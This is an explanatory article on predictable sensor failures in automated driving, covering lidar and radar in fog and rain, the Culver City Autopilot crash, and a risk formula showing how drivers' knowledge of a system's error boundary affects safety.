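# Predictable sensor failures as a safety property: lidar and radar in automated driving

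## What does it mean for a sensor to fail predictably?

Cars that automate some or all of the driving sense their surroundings mainly with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each works badly in some conditions. Fog shortens the range of lidar, for example, and many radar-based systems brake late or not at all for a stopped vehicle. Such a failure is predictable to the extent that someone who can act on it knows beforehand when it will happen. An engineer can then make the car slow down in fog, and a driver can take over before the car reaches the stopped vehicle.

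On 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S was following another vehicle in the carpool lane of a motorway in Culver City, California. Its driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control, and set a cruising speed of 80 mph (129 km/h), but traffic was holding the car to about 21 mph. A fire truck stood diagonally across the lane ahead with its emergency lights flashing. Three to four seconds before the crash, the vehicle in front moved right to go round the truck. With no vehicle left to follow, the Tesla sped up and hit the truck at 31 mph (50 km/h). The driver, who told investigators that he never saw the truck, had neither braked nor steered, and he reported no injuries.

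The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) that Tesla had warned of this kind of failure in the owner's manual. Tesla wrote that the cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph and when the vehicle in front moves away to reveal one. The crash happened in nearly this way, though the car never got near 50 mph. The driver had the manual but had not read it. A salesman had shown him how to use Autopilot, and after six months with the car he thought it was reliable. The car's software registered a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact, about 20 feet from the truck, and sounded a warning too late to help. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance (leaving to a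 system a task that it cannot reliably do), and to a design that let him stop paying attention.

### How the three sensors work

A lidar sends out a short pulse of laser light and times the echo. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that arrives after a third of a microsecond comes from an object 50 metres away. By sweeping many beams across the scene, the sensor builds up a three-dimensional "point cloud". *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019), a study from the carmaker Daimler, tested a roof-mounted scanner with 64 beams that records about 1.3 million points a second. Its range is 120 metres for a pale surface but only 50 metres for a dark one, which reflects less light. The receiver picks up a continuous trace of light intensity, and the sensor turns the peaks in that trace into points. A typical lidar passes on only the two or three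 strongest peaks per beam and discards the rest (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026, *Fog-FWL*).

Radar does something similar with radio waves, usually at 77 to 79 gigahertz. The echoes give an object's distance and direction, and their Doppler shift (the change in frequency) gives the speed at which it approaches or recedes. Radar needs no daylight and copes well with bad weather, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what goes wrong with all three sensors. But radar has trouble sorting the echoes. Signs, bridges and barriers produce unwanted echoes, which engineers call clutter, and a stopped car is hard to distinguish from these objects because it doesn't move either.

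A camera focuses whatever light there is onto a chip and emits nothing itself. Software, now usually a neural network, then has to work out from the pixels what is in the picture. The camera is the richest of the three sources because it captures the colour of a traffic light and the wording of a sign. But a single image contains no direct measurement of distance, so the software has to estimate it from geometry, and darkness, glare, rain and dirt all spoil the image.

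### Who watches the road

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes by itself only when it calculates that a collision is imminent. Partial automation, such as Autopilot in the Culver City car, controls both steering and speed. In all three cases the driver watches the road. *Levels of Automation*, a chart for the public from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor."

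The engineering body SAE International defines the levels in its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 and partial automation is Level 2. Emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment. SAE assigns roles by the design of the system, regardless of what the person behind the wheel is doing, so the man in Culver City was still the driver even though he had been eating a bagel. Likewise, a driver who stops watching during cruise control still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

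At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. Driverless operation begins at Level 4, where the system does all the driving within a limited area and the people in the car are passengers. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in US cities, reported in February that its cars had covered nearly 200 million driverless miles using cameras, lidar and radar together. Nobody in such a car is responsible for noticing a lidar malfunction, so either the software must detect it or engineers must have designed the system so that the malfunction makes no difference.

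### Broken parts, missed objects and false alarms

A lidar can fail because a part breaks, as when its laser loses power, or because of conditions such as fog, even when nothing is broken. Replacing it with a new one of the same model fixes only the first problem. Possenti and colleagues call both "faults", but engineers analyse them under separate safety standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for the limitations of parts that work as designed. The circumstance that turns a limitation into dangerous behaviour, such as fog, is its triggering condition. The limitation returns whenever that condition does, so people can learn it in advance, whereas an engineer can give only a probability that a particular laser will fail this year. A limitation also affects every car of the same type in the same fog bank.

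A system can miss an object that is there, or it can react to one that is not. The second error is called a false alarm, and braking because of it is called false braking or phantom braking. Steps that reduce one error often increase the other. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the adaptive cruise control of Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E does not slow down for stationary vehicles. Ford chose this limit because at long range the sensors may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for a bridge endangers the traffic behind. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) documents this choice in its account of two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation. The NTSB also found that the owner's manual did not specifically mention the limit, so drivers could not have learned from the manual the exact speed that Ford's engineers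 knew.

False alarms can be predictable too. In July 2025 Tesla told Australian owners who had complained of phantom braking in tunnels that this was a "known-limitation" of its cruise control, according to *For your safety we strongly advise against it* (Chesterton, 2025), published on the motoring site CarsGuide. Tunnels are among the easiest triggering conditions to recognise.

### Four questions about lidar in fog

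"Predictable" covers several kinds of knowledge, and a person can have some without the others. It helps to put four questions to anybody who might prevent the crash:

- Do they know which condition causes the failure?
- Do they know what that condition does to the sensor?
- Do they know how large the effect is?
- Can they recognise the condition in time to act?

Everyone agrees that fog is such a condition for lidar, and its effect is well understood. Droplets scatter some of the laser light back to the sensor, which creates false points close to the car. They also weaken the echoes from real objects until some of these disappear. Where the fog's echo is stronger than the object's, a false point replaces the real one, so fog can cause a false alarm and a missed object in the same beam. Researchers know the mechanism well enough to simulate it. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset,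 contains each scene in clear air and in simulated fog with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres.

The size of the effect is harder to predict. Bijelic and colleagues tested four lidars in a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, that could hold fog at a chosen density. A person carried a pale target away from the sensors until they no longer detected any point on it. With visibility below 40 metres, the lidars lost the target well short of 25 metres. The researchers treat the results as an upper bound because the fog had wetted the targets, which probably improved the sensors' performance. The NTSB calculates in its 2026 report that a car travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) on a dry road has to start braking 146 feet (about 45 metres) before a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. A car that relied on one of these lidars alone at that speed in such fog would hit the vehicle.

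Those figures are useful, but they cover only four scanners, now old, in uniform fog. Fog on real roads is patchy. Ikeda and colleagues, from Keio University and Sony, imitated this in a car park by blowing fog from a machine between a lidar and cars parked 10 to 20 metres away. In their hardest setting, where the fog cut the echoes from a car to less than 40% of their clear-air strength, the true echo was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of the beams, compared with 65.8% in the middle setting. A lidar that reports three peaks per beam would therefore lose about two thirds of its points on a car at most 20 metres away in the hardest setting, and a single visibility figure for that stretch of road would be little help in predicting the loss. Engineers can know the size of the effect in advance for a tested sensor in uniform fog, but not for a patch of fog the vehicle has yet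 to reach, so a great deal depends on recognising the condition when it occurs.

### Four observers

The sensor's designer, the vehicle's engineer, the driver, and the vehicle's software can each do something about a failure. Later sections examine each of them. Their ability to predict a failure can differ widely, as it does in fog.

The sensor's designer has access to the full trace of returning light, including weak echoes that never become points, but the vehicle engineer who buys the lidar normally does not. Commercial lidars do not output the trace, and Ikeda and colleagues could record it only because they had built their own sensor and could tap its circuits. An object behind fog may therefore leave a faint bump in the trace that the designer could recover with better processing, but be missing from the data the vehicle engineer receives. The vehicle engineer does know how fast the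 car goes, how long it takes to stop and what other sensors it carries, and can make the car slow down when the lidar loses range. The engineer can also exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather in which the system is meant to work.

A driver can see fog, and may well notice it before the system is in any difficulty, but cannot tell how much it will affect the system. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, part of the Model Y manual, advises against using cruise control when heavy rain, snow or fog makes a constant speed inappropriate. It gives no visibility in metres, and adds that its list of difficult situations is incomplete and that the function can cancel at any time for unforeseen reasons. The Model Y works mainly with cameras, but drivers of cars that use lidar or radar are in the same position. Stopped vehicles are harder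 for the driver to judge than fog, because one that the system will brake for and one that it will miss can look exactly alike.

Finally, the software has to notice while driving that its own sensing has got worse, which engineers call degradation detection. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) describes a measure of visibility that each car computes from its own sensor data, so that the software can tell fog from rain and judge how thick it is. Waymo published no error rate with it. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about a ground robot driven through a tunnel filled with artificial smoke. A thin point cloud can also result from the shape of the tunnel, the surface of the walls or the robot's own movement, so the system combined twelve signs instead of relying on one. These included the number of points, their brightness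 and the disagreement between the positions computed from lidar and from radar. A neural network learned what the signs look like in clear air and raised an alarm when they departed from that pattern. The robot then switched to navigating by radar, which it did in both smoke runs, once when the lidar data slowly deteriorated and once when they stopped coming.

Whether that is "in time" depends on the vehicle's speed. The robot's lidar delivered about five scans a second, and the software averaged its alarm signal over the latest fifty scans, or about ten seconds. A drastic change would trigger the alarm sooner, and a separate check caught any gap in the data longer than 1.5 seconds. This is quick enough for a slow robot in a tunnel, but a car at 62 mph travels more than 40 metres in 1.5 seconds and nearly 280 metres in ten.

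## Why can two systems with the same accuracy differ in safety?

Suppose two driving systems each make one dangerous error per thousand encounters, where an encounter is anything on the road that calls for a response, such as a bend, a merging lorry or a stopped car. The first system makes nearly all its errors in fog, while the second's errors follow no pattern a driver could notice. Their error rates are equal, but a driver who knows that the first system fails in fog can take over when fog comes, and the driver of the second car has no such cue.

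In research on how people work with automated systems, a system's error boundary is the line between the situations it handles correctly and those in which it errs. A person's mental model is their working idea of what the system does and when it will fail. Drivers can make up for a system's errors only as far as their mental model matches the error boundary.

### The risk that remains when a driver takes over

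A short formula makes the comparison exact. It needs five quantities, each a number between 0 and 1:

- e is the share of encounters in which the system would err if nobody intervened.
- c is the share of those errors that fall in one condition the driver can recognise, such as fog.
- f is the share of all encounters that happen in that condition.
- q is the share of encounters in the condition in which the driver takes over.
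- h is the driver's own error rate when driving in the condition.

Things can go wrong in three ways. The system may err outside the condition, where nothing prompts the driver to act, and this happens in e(1 − c) of all encounters. It may err in the condition while the driver leaves it in control, which happens in ec(1 − q). Or the driver takes over and makes a mistake, which happens in qfh. The remaining risk, R, is the sum:

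R = e(1 − c) + ec(1 − q) + qfh = e(1 − qc) + qfh

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a system alone makes errors in 0.1% of encounters (e = 0.001) and that 2% of encounters happen in fog (f = 0.02). The driver always takes over in fog (q = 1) and makes errors in 0.05% of those encounters (h = 0.0005). In 100,000 encounters, the system alone would make 100 errors, and 2,000 encounters would happen in fog. If 90 of the 100 errors fall in fog (c = 0.9), the driver prevents all 90 but makes one. With the ten errors outside fog, the total is 11, so R = 0.00011. If the errors are spread evenly, only two fall in fog (c = 0.02). The driver prevents both but again makes one, so the total is 99 and R = 0.00099. The risk is nine times as high in the second case, although the two systems are equally accurate.

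The advantage depends on the driver acting. It shrinks as q falls, and at q = 0 nothing is left of it:

| Share of foggy encounters in which the driver takes over (q) | Errors per 100,000 encounters, 90% of system errors in fog | Errors per 100,000 encounters, system errors evenly spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 55.5 | 99.5 |
| 0.1 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |

The driver in Culver City, who had not read Tesla's warning, was in the bottom row. Later sections address the empirical questions of how many drivers know their system's limits and how many respond in time.

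The formula also shows that taking over helps only if the system's error rate within the condition, ec/f, is higher than the driver's. In the example, the first system errs in 4.5% of foggy encounters and the driver in 0.05%, so taking over would help even if the driver were many times worse in fog than assumed. The second system errs in only 0.1% of foggy encounters, so taking over from it gains almost nothing.

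A condition is therefore useful only if it contains a large share of the system's errors (high c) and is rare (low f). The condition "the car is moving" contains all of the errors, but c and f are then both 1, so the driver has to drive the whole time and R equals h.

Fog hampers people too, and if a condition impaired the driver and the system equally, there would be nothing to gain. But there is some evidence that people and machines tend to fail on different things. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes people and AI models make when labelling images. Their mistakes differed consistently, even where the model was more accurate overall, and a simple method of combining their answers did better than people alone, the AI alone or two AIs together. This supports the idea that h can be low where the system's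 error rate is high, but labelling images is very different from driving in fog, so the study doesn't give a value for h.

The formula counts all errors equally, although hitting a parked lorry at speed is worse than braking for a shadow. It assumes that the driver never corrects the system's errors outside the known condition, though an attentive driver sometimes will. It also assumes that a driver who takes over in only half of the foggy encounters catches half of the errors there, which may not hold if those encounters are easier or harder than the rest. The formula also applies without a human driver. If an engineer programs the car to slow down in fog, q becomes the share of foggy encounters in which the software detects the fog, and h becomes the error rate at the lower speed.

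### Learning an error boundary by trial and error

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn an error boundary from experience. Participants played a computer game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Players could accept it or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so accepting made money on average only where Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

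The researchers decided at random which objects counted as defective, so the players could not learn to judge the objects for themselves. Only players who learned when Marvin erred could score high. In the formula, h was zero because the button never gave a wrong answer, and the cost of taking over was the 4 cents that the player might have earned.

For each version of the game, the researchers hired 25 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them about $20 an hour on average. They discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't playing seriously. This probably also excluded some honest players who had failed to learn, so the results may overstate people's ability.

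On average, the players did learn. In one version of the game, Marvin erred only on small circles. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, but then wrongly trusted it on small blue circles. She learned to override it on the blue ones, made one more mistake on a red one, and only then settled on the correct rule, which was to override Marvin on small circles of any colour. She made most of her mistakes before round 45.

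Simple error boundaries were easier to learn than complex ones. Workers scored higher when Marvin erred only on red squares, for example, than when it erred on both red squares and small circles. The colours and shapes varied from worker to worker, so that one eye-catching feature could not explain the difference. Scores also generally fell as the objects gained visible features, because each new feature gave workers more rules to consider.

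To study consistency, the researchers varied how closely Marvin's errors followed a rule. In the strict version, Marvin erred on every object that fitted the rule. In two looser versions, it erred on 85% or 70% of those objects. It never erred on other objects in any version. Workers learned these boundaries too, and the share who made the best choice rose towards 100%. But looser rules made it harder for them to trust Marvin when it was right.

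In the last version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not. The workers barely learned, and the share who made the best choice stayed close to half throughout the game. The payoffs may partly explain this. Accepting Marvin's answer for an object outside the rule now earned 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents in the strict version. A worker who had discovered the rule would have gained little by using it, and repeated losses of 16 cents made the rule harder to discover.

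Driving systems also err on both sides of the boundary, and far less often. In the invented example above, the system with 90% of its errors in fog still handles more than 95% of foggy encounters correctly. A driver who learned only from experience would conclude that it copes well with fog. Only someone who can count errors over a great many encounters can see this kind of boundary, so somebody has to tell the driver about it, or the car has to give a warning.

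Bansal and colleagues point out that errors can also seem erratic because the person and the machine may not have access to the same features. An engineer with the radar data may be able to tell apart stopped cars that look alike to the driver. So c depends on who is observing. For the engineer, 90% of the errors may fall in a well-defined condition, while hardly any may fall in a condition that the driver of the same car can recognise.

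Driving differs from a paid online game in ways that affect how far the game's results carry over to the road. Players had to make a decision in every round and saw the result at once. A driver has to notice unprompted that there is a decision to make, often within seconds, and may use a system for months without meeting an error. The game described objects by a few clear features, whereas a road scene has no such list. The most a player could lose on an object was 16 cents. Nearly all of these differences make the driver's task harder, so it would be surprising if drivers learned a boundary that the players could not. The players' success with simple boundaries is much weaker evidence that drivers will learn them too.

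Little earlier work had compared different patterns of AI errors, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper on mental models published online in July in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

### Constant and variable errors in a milk plant

Older experiments concern factory operators, who supervise an automatic process and can switch to manual control. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, ran two experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. A pump sent raw milk through a heater, and the operator could set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The researchers gave the pump no error, a constant error or a variable one, and did the same for the display of its flow rate.

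An operator can correct for a constant error, but not for one that changes from moment to moment. If a pump always delivers 10% too much, the operator can ask for correspondingly less. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020), a thesis that repeated earlier pump experiments at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, reports that trust followed the same pattern in the original experiments. Trust tended to grow with experience when the pump was exact or its error was constant, but not when the error varied. A small erratic fault could reduce trust more than a large constant one.

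Lee's own results were different. She tested twelve male students but excluded three from the analysis because they had let the plant crash. Trust grew with experience when the pump error varied but not when it was constant. The students also pasteurised less of the milk under the constant error, 90.8% compared with 95.1% under the variable one. Only errors in the display fitted the older pattern. Average trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with one that varied at random.

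The sizes of the errors may explain the reversal. Lee's constant error was 10%, about five times the 2% standard deviation of her variable error. Some students never worked out what was wrong with the pump, and people cannot correct for a constant error they haven't noticed. With nine people and unequal errors, the replication doesn't refute the idea that people cope better with constant errors, but it weakens the case for treating that idea as established fact.

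Both studies measured trust, not safety. Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted, took over from automation they distrusted, and monitored automation less the more they trusted it. Drivers whose car errs only in fog may come to trust it on clear days, stop watching the road, and fail to notice when fog begins. An erratic system might keep its drivers more alert. The formula treats c and q as independent, but a high c could lower q, which would cancel some of the benefit of a high c.

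People also differ in how much they use automation, regardless of its pattern of errors. Of the nine students whose results Lee analysed, three always ran the pump by hand and three always left it in automatic, whatever fault she had introduced.

### How a better update can make matters worse

A person's mental model of a system is based on how the system behaved when they learned it, so a software update that reduces the number of errors can also make them occur in situations where nobody expects them.

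The first system in the invented example makes 100 errors per 100,000 encounters, 90 of them in fog, where the driver always takes over. The remaining risk is 0.00011. Two hypothetical updates would each halve the errors to 50.

The first update removes 50 of the errors in fog and changes nothing else. Forty errors remain in fog and ten outside it, so c = 0.8. The risk is still 0.00011 because the driver was already preventing the errors that the update removed. The second update leaves 50 errors spread evenly over all conditions. The driver still takes over in fog, but only one of the 50 errors now occurs there, so the risk rises to 0.0005. Although the software makes half as many errors as it did before the update, the driver and car together make more than four times as many.

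Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem with the assembly-line game in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. According to *Creating better AI partners*, Microsoft's own account of the research, players had 75 rounds to learn Marvin's errors before an update changed those errors. When the new errors contradicted what the players had learned, players and the AI performed worse together.

The researchers borrowed the term "backward compatible" from software engineering. An update is backward compatible to the extent that the new version still gets right what the old version got right. The first of the two invented updates is fully compatible, but the second introduces errors in clear weather that the old version did not make. Developers can train a model for compatibility by penalising new errors more heavily than old ones. According to Microsoft, in some cases this causes no significant loss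 of accuracy. Where the loss would be too great, users need an explanation of what has changed.

The harm from an update may be temporary, because drivers can learn when the updated system fails if the pattern is simple enough. But an update reaches many cars at about the same time, so many drivers will have the same outdated expectations until they learn the new pattern.

### When the erratic system is safer

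Predictability can make up for only a limited number of extra failures. Suppose the drivers of a predictable system and an erratic one behave identically in fog, so that qfh is the same for both and cancels out. The predictable system is then safer as long as its error rate is less than (1 − qf)/(1 − qc) times that of the erratic one. With the values used above, and with drivers taking over in every foggy encounter (q = 1), this factor is 9.8, so the predictable system can make nearly ten times as many errors and still leave less risk. If drivers take over in only half of the foggy encounters, the factor falls to 1.8. If they take over in a tenth, it falls to 1.1, and a simple count of errors is almost as good a guide to safety as the formula.

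This comparison slightly favours the predictable system, because it assumes that the driver of the erratic car also takes over in fog. When a system errs less often than its driver would, the driver should not take over. An erratic system that makes ten errors per 100,000 encounters, with a driver who never intervenes, has a risk of 0.0001. The predictable system, with 100 errors and a perfectly disciplined driver, has a risk of 0.00011. The erratic system is the better choice here, and it also requires no action from the driver.

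Bansal and colleagues likewise advise developers to choose, between two models of similar accuracy, the one whose errors are more consistent. If that model is somewhat less accurate, the developer should estimate how many errors people will let through with each model and weigh this against the difference in accuracy. They expect that a negligible loss of accuracy will often bring a larger gain in the combined performance of the person and the AI. This is plausible for a doctor who reviews every recommendation, but less so for a driver who may not be watching the road.

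The quantity c is probably the hardest in the formula to establish, and the remaining risk is very sensitive to it. With q = 1, lowering c from 0.9 to 0.8 nearly doubles the risk, to 0.00021, and at c = 0.6 the risk is 0.00041. Measuring c requires counting the errors that happen outside the known condition, which nobody was looking for. A manufacturer that has recorded ninety failures in fog and ten elsewhere may have a system that fails mainly in fog, or may have done most of its testing in fog.

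## How do weather and difficult surfaces affect lidar and radar?

Fog droplets weaken a lidar pulse by scattering light out of the beam. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so the share that reaches an object at distance R is exp(−aR), where a, the extinction coefficient, is higher in denser fog. The echo returns through the same fog, so the share that survives the round trip is exp(−2aR).

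Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility V, the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. Setting exp(−aV) = 0.05 gives an attenuation coefficient of a = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses this value when adding artificial fog to clear-weather driving data.

For an object 50 metres away in 100-metre visibility, a is 0.03 per metre and 2aR is 3, so about 5% of the light survives. Halving the visibility to 50 metres doubles a to 0.06 per metre and 2aR to 6, so only about 0.25% survives, one-twentieth as much.

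Even in clear air an echo weakens with the square of the distance, because the light spreads out. Putting the two losses together gives a rough idea of range. One of the scanners that Bijelic and colleagues tested can detect a pale surface at 120 metres and a dark one at 50 metres in clear air. In fog, its limit is the distance at which exp(−2aR)/R² has dropped to the value it has at the clear-air limit:

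| Visibility | Light that survives the round trip to 50 m | Calculated range, pale surface | Calculated range, dark surface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear air | nearly all | 120 m | 50 m |
| 500 m | 55% | 76 m | 39 m |
| 165 m | 16% | 49 m | 29 m |
| 100 m | 5% | 38 m | 24 m |
| 50 m | 0.25% | 26 m | 17 m |
| 40 m | 0.06% | 22 m | 16 m |

The calculation ignores sunlight and echoes from the fog itself, so real ranges may well be shorter. Even so, it shows that drivers who judge the lidar's range by how far they can see will overestimate it. A visibility of 100 metres means, by definition, that a person can just make out a large dark object about 100 metres away in daylight. At that visibility, this lidar would fail to detect even pale surfaces beyond 38 metres, which is less than the 45 metres or so that a car at 62 mph needs to stop.

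A stronger laser helps little when visibility is poor. Ten times the power would raise the range for a pale surface from 120 to about 380 metres in clear air, but only from 22 to 33 metres when visibility is 40 metres.

### Echoes from the fog itself

Fog droplets also send light back to the sensor. In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021) worked out what the receiver picks up when a solid object and fog lie in the same beam. The object produces one sharp echo, while the fog's echo is spread out over time because every droplet between the sensor and the object contributes a little. The nearest droplets contribute most because their light travels the shortest distance, so the false points appear close to the car.

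The strength of the fog's echo hardly depends on the object's distance, but the object's own echo weakens rapidly with distance. In one case that Hahner and colleagues plotted, the fog's echo was already stronger than that of an object 30 metres away.

False points are therefore most common in directions where nothing solid is nearby. In a real foggy scene that Hahner and colleagues examined, the road had a hill on its left and open ground behind the guardrail on its right, and false points appeared only on the right. A simulation study, *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024), produced the same pattern, and in its densest fog the detection software falsely detected vehicles and pedestrians near the car. An empty road ahead is also an open direction, so fog can cause false alarms there.

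Many lidars can report the last echo of each pulse as well as the strongest. This helps when a weak echo from an object arrives after a strong one from the fog. But if the object's echo is too weak to register, the last echo also comes from the fog. Hahner and colleagues still found many false points among the last echoes.

The receiver can make the effect of fog worse. Some newer lidars count single photons with an array of tiny detectors, and a detector that has just registered a photon cannot register another for a short time, called the dead time. Light from nearby fog arrives first and occupies some of the detectors, so fewer are free to detect light from the car behind the fog. Ikeda and colleagues had to include dead time in their fog simulator.

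Another lidar design sends out a continuous beam of changing frequency and compares the returning light with an internal copy. *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset recorded with such sensors from the manufacturer Aeva, describes them as more robust to fog and direct sunlight. The comparison helps reject light that isn't part of the signal, but it can't recover light that fog has scattered out of the beam, so the factor exp(−2aR) applies to these sensors too. Their robustness is best read as a manufacturer's claim until someone compares their range with that of a pulsed lidar in fog of known density.

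### What tests in fog have measured

Bijelic and colleagues made their early measurements with two 64-beam scanners from Velodyne and two four-layer scanners from Ibeo, all with a wavelength of 905 nanometres. With visibility below 40 metres, they measured a range well short of 25 metres, which fits the 22 metres calculated above. All the scanners except the oldest gave ranges within half a metre of each other despite differing greatly in resolution and construction, as one would expect if fog limits the range and sensor design matters little.

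The researchers also tried to tune one of the Velodyne scanners, which has power levels from 0 to 7. In bad conditions, its automatic control settled at level 5 on average. They suspect that strong echoes from nearby fog caused the control to limit the power. Raising the power by hand and adjusting the noise threshold increased the range by a few metres at most.

Fogs with the same visibility can affect lidar differently depending on the size of their droplets. The chamber could produce fog with small or large droplets. At a visibility of about 13 metres, all four scanners did worse with small droplets than with large ones, but in thinner fog they did as well or better with small droplets. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) therefore calculates both the loss of light and the fog's echo from the droplet sizes. The usual shortcut for the echo, a backscatter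 coefficient of 0.046/V, depends only on the visibility, V.

More recent tests have taken place outside the chamber. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, drove a car with two roof-mounted lidars through heavy artificial fog on a closed track in South Korea. He measured the fog's density from the lidar echoes it produced within three metres of the car, and obtained an extinction coefficient of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre in two separate recordings. From this he calculated that the lidars had a maximum detection range of 17 to 19 metres. For each of six runs, he fitted a version of the estimate to the other runs, and on average it came within 2 metres of the distance at which the lidar first detected the object.

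His conversion from density to distance divides 3.912 by the extinction coefficient and wrongly describes 3.912 as the constant for a 5% threshold. The constant for 5% is ln(20), or about 3.0, while 3.912 is for 2%. By the usual 5% definition, visibility on the track was therefore only about 14 metres. This doesn't affect the measured detection distances, but the lower figure is the appropriate one for comparing this fog with the chamber's.

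A lidar can lose true echoes well before fog becomes dense. In the mildest fog setting in Ikeda and colleagues' work with a single-photon lidar, a car's echoes retained at least 70% of their strength, yet a lidar that keeps two peaks per beam would still have lost the true echo in about a fifth of the beams. This loss depends on the receiver's design, and exp(−2aR) alone doesn't predict it.

Natural fog is harder to interpret than either kind of artificial fog. The UK's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office pointed lidars, radars and cameras at fixed targets in a field in Cardington, England, from January 2022 to March 2024. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) analyses selected days from that period. During a fog in which visibility fell to 49 metres, the brightness of a lidar target rose and fell with visibility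 below about 750 metres and was flat above that. But the lidar recorded more points on the target in thick fog than in thin fog. Smith and colleagues suspect that water on the target scattered more light towards the sensor. Judging the lidar only by the number of points on that target would have made it seem to work better in thick fog.

### Does a longer wavelength help?

Most car lidars use light of 905 or 1550 nanometres. Cheap silicon detectors work at 905 nanometres, while 1550 nanometres requires more expensive ones. But light at 1550 nanometres is less dangerous to the eye, so the laser can be stronger. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* gives a range of about 100 metres at 905 nanometres and up to 300 metres at 1550. *Advances in LiDAR Hardware Technology* lists a range of up to 200 metres for 905-nanometre sensors when the surface reflects 10% of the light, which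 would make the range advantage of 1550 nanometres much smaller.

Sources disagree about which lidar wavelength works better in fog. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a review, reports that 1550-nanometre light is less sensitive to fog. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) cites a study in which a 905-nanometre device could measure distances up to 60% longer in fog, and notes that water absorbs more light at 1550 nanometres.

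An empirical formula from optical communications, given in *Integrated THz/FSO Communications*, resolves part of the contradiction. According to the formula, haze and thin fog weaken the longer wavelength less. At a visibility of one kilometre, the difference over the round trip to an object 100 metres away is about half a decibel, or roughly a tenth of the light. When visibility is below 500 metres, the formula no longer depends on wavelength and becomes equivalent to 3/V, where V is the visibility. An older laboratory experiment with fog and smoke, which Bijelic and colleagues cite, also found that wavelength had no effect between 600 and 1500 nanometres when visibility was below 500 metres.

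So the longer wavelength helps mainly where fog is hardly a problem. In dense fog, its remaining advantage is that it allows a stronger laser, but the extra power adds only a few metres of range.

### Rain, snow, spray, dust and exhaust

Bad weather can remove real points from lidar data or add false ones. *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* ranks false points as the most severe effect. That ranking makes sense for cleaning up the data, but missing points are the greater danger for a car approaching an obstacle at speed.

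**Rain** can weaken a lidar's returns, and large drops close to the sensor can produce false points. Raindrops are much larger and much further apart than fog droplets, and much of the light they scatter continues forwards, so a lidar loses less light in rain than the drop in visibility might suggest. *Bounded Graph Conditioning for LiDAR 3D Object Detection Under Sensor Degradation* cites a study on real roads in which both the number of points and their brightness dropped substantially as rain increased. At Cardington, Smith and colleagues found that brightness fell in very heavy rain while the number of points on the target rose, as it had in fog. In a second, lighter spell of rain the same day, brightness had no strong relation to the rain rate. The Cardington targets were highly reflective boards at fixed positions, and a wet board may scatter light in ways that a wet car doesn't. Smith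 and colleagues warn against applying the pattern to other objects.

Artificial rain has its own problems. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) used sprinklers on an outdoor track. They could cover 112 metres with rain of 10 millimetres an hour but only 28 metres with rain of 50 millimetres an hour, so the heaviest rain acted on the shortest stretch of the beam. Smith and colleagues describe another test in which the lidar recorded the showers from the sprinklers as vertical pillars.

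**Snow** also removes real points and adds false ones, and it sticks to the sensor. *WeatherMamba* reports that experiments with controlled snowfall found weaker echoes, light scattered back from flakes, false detections and contamination. Cardington had too little snow for a thorough analysis.

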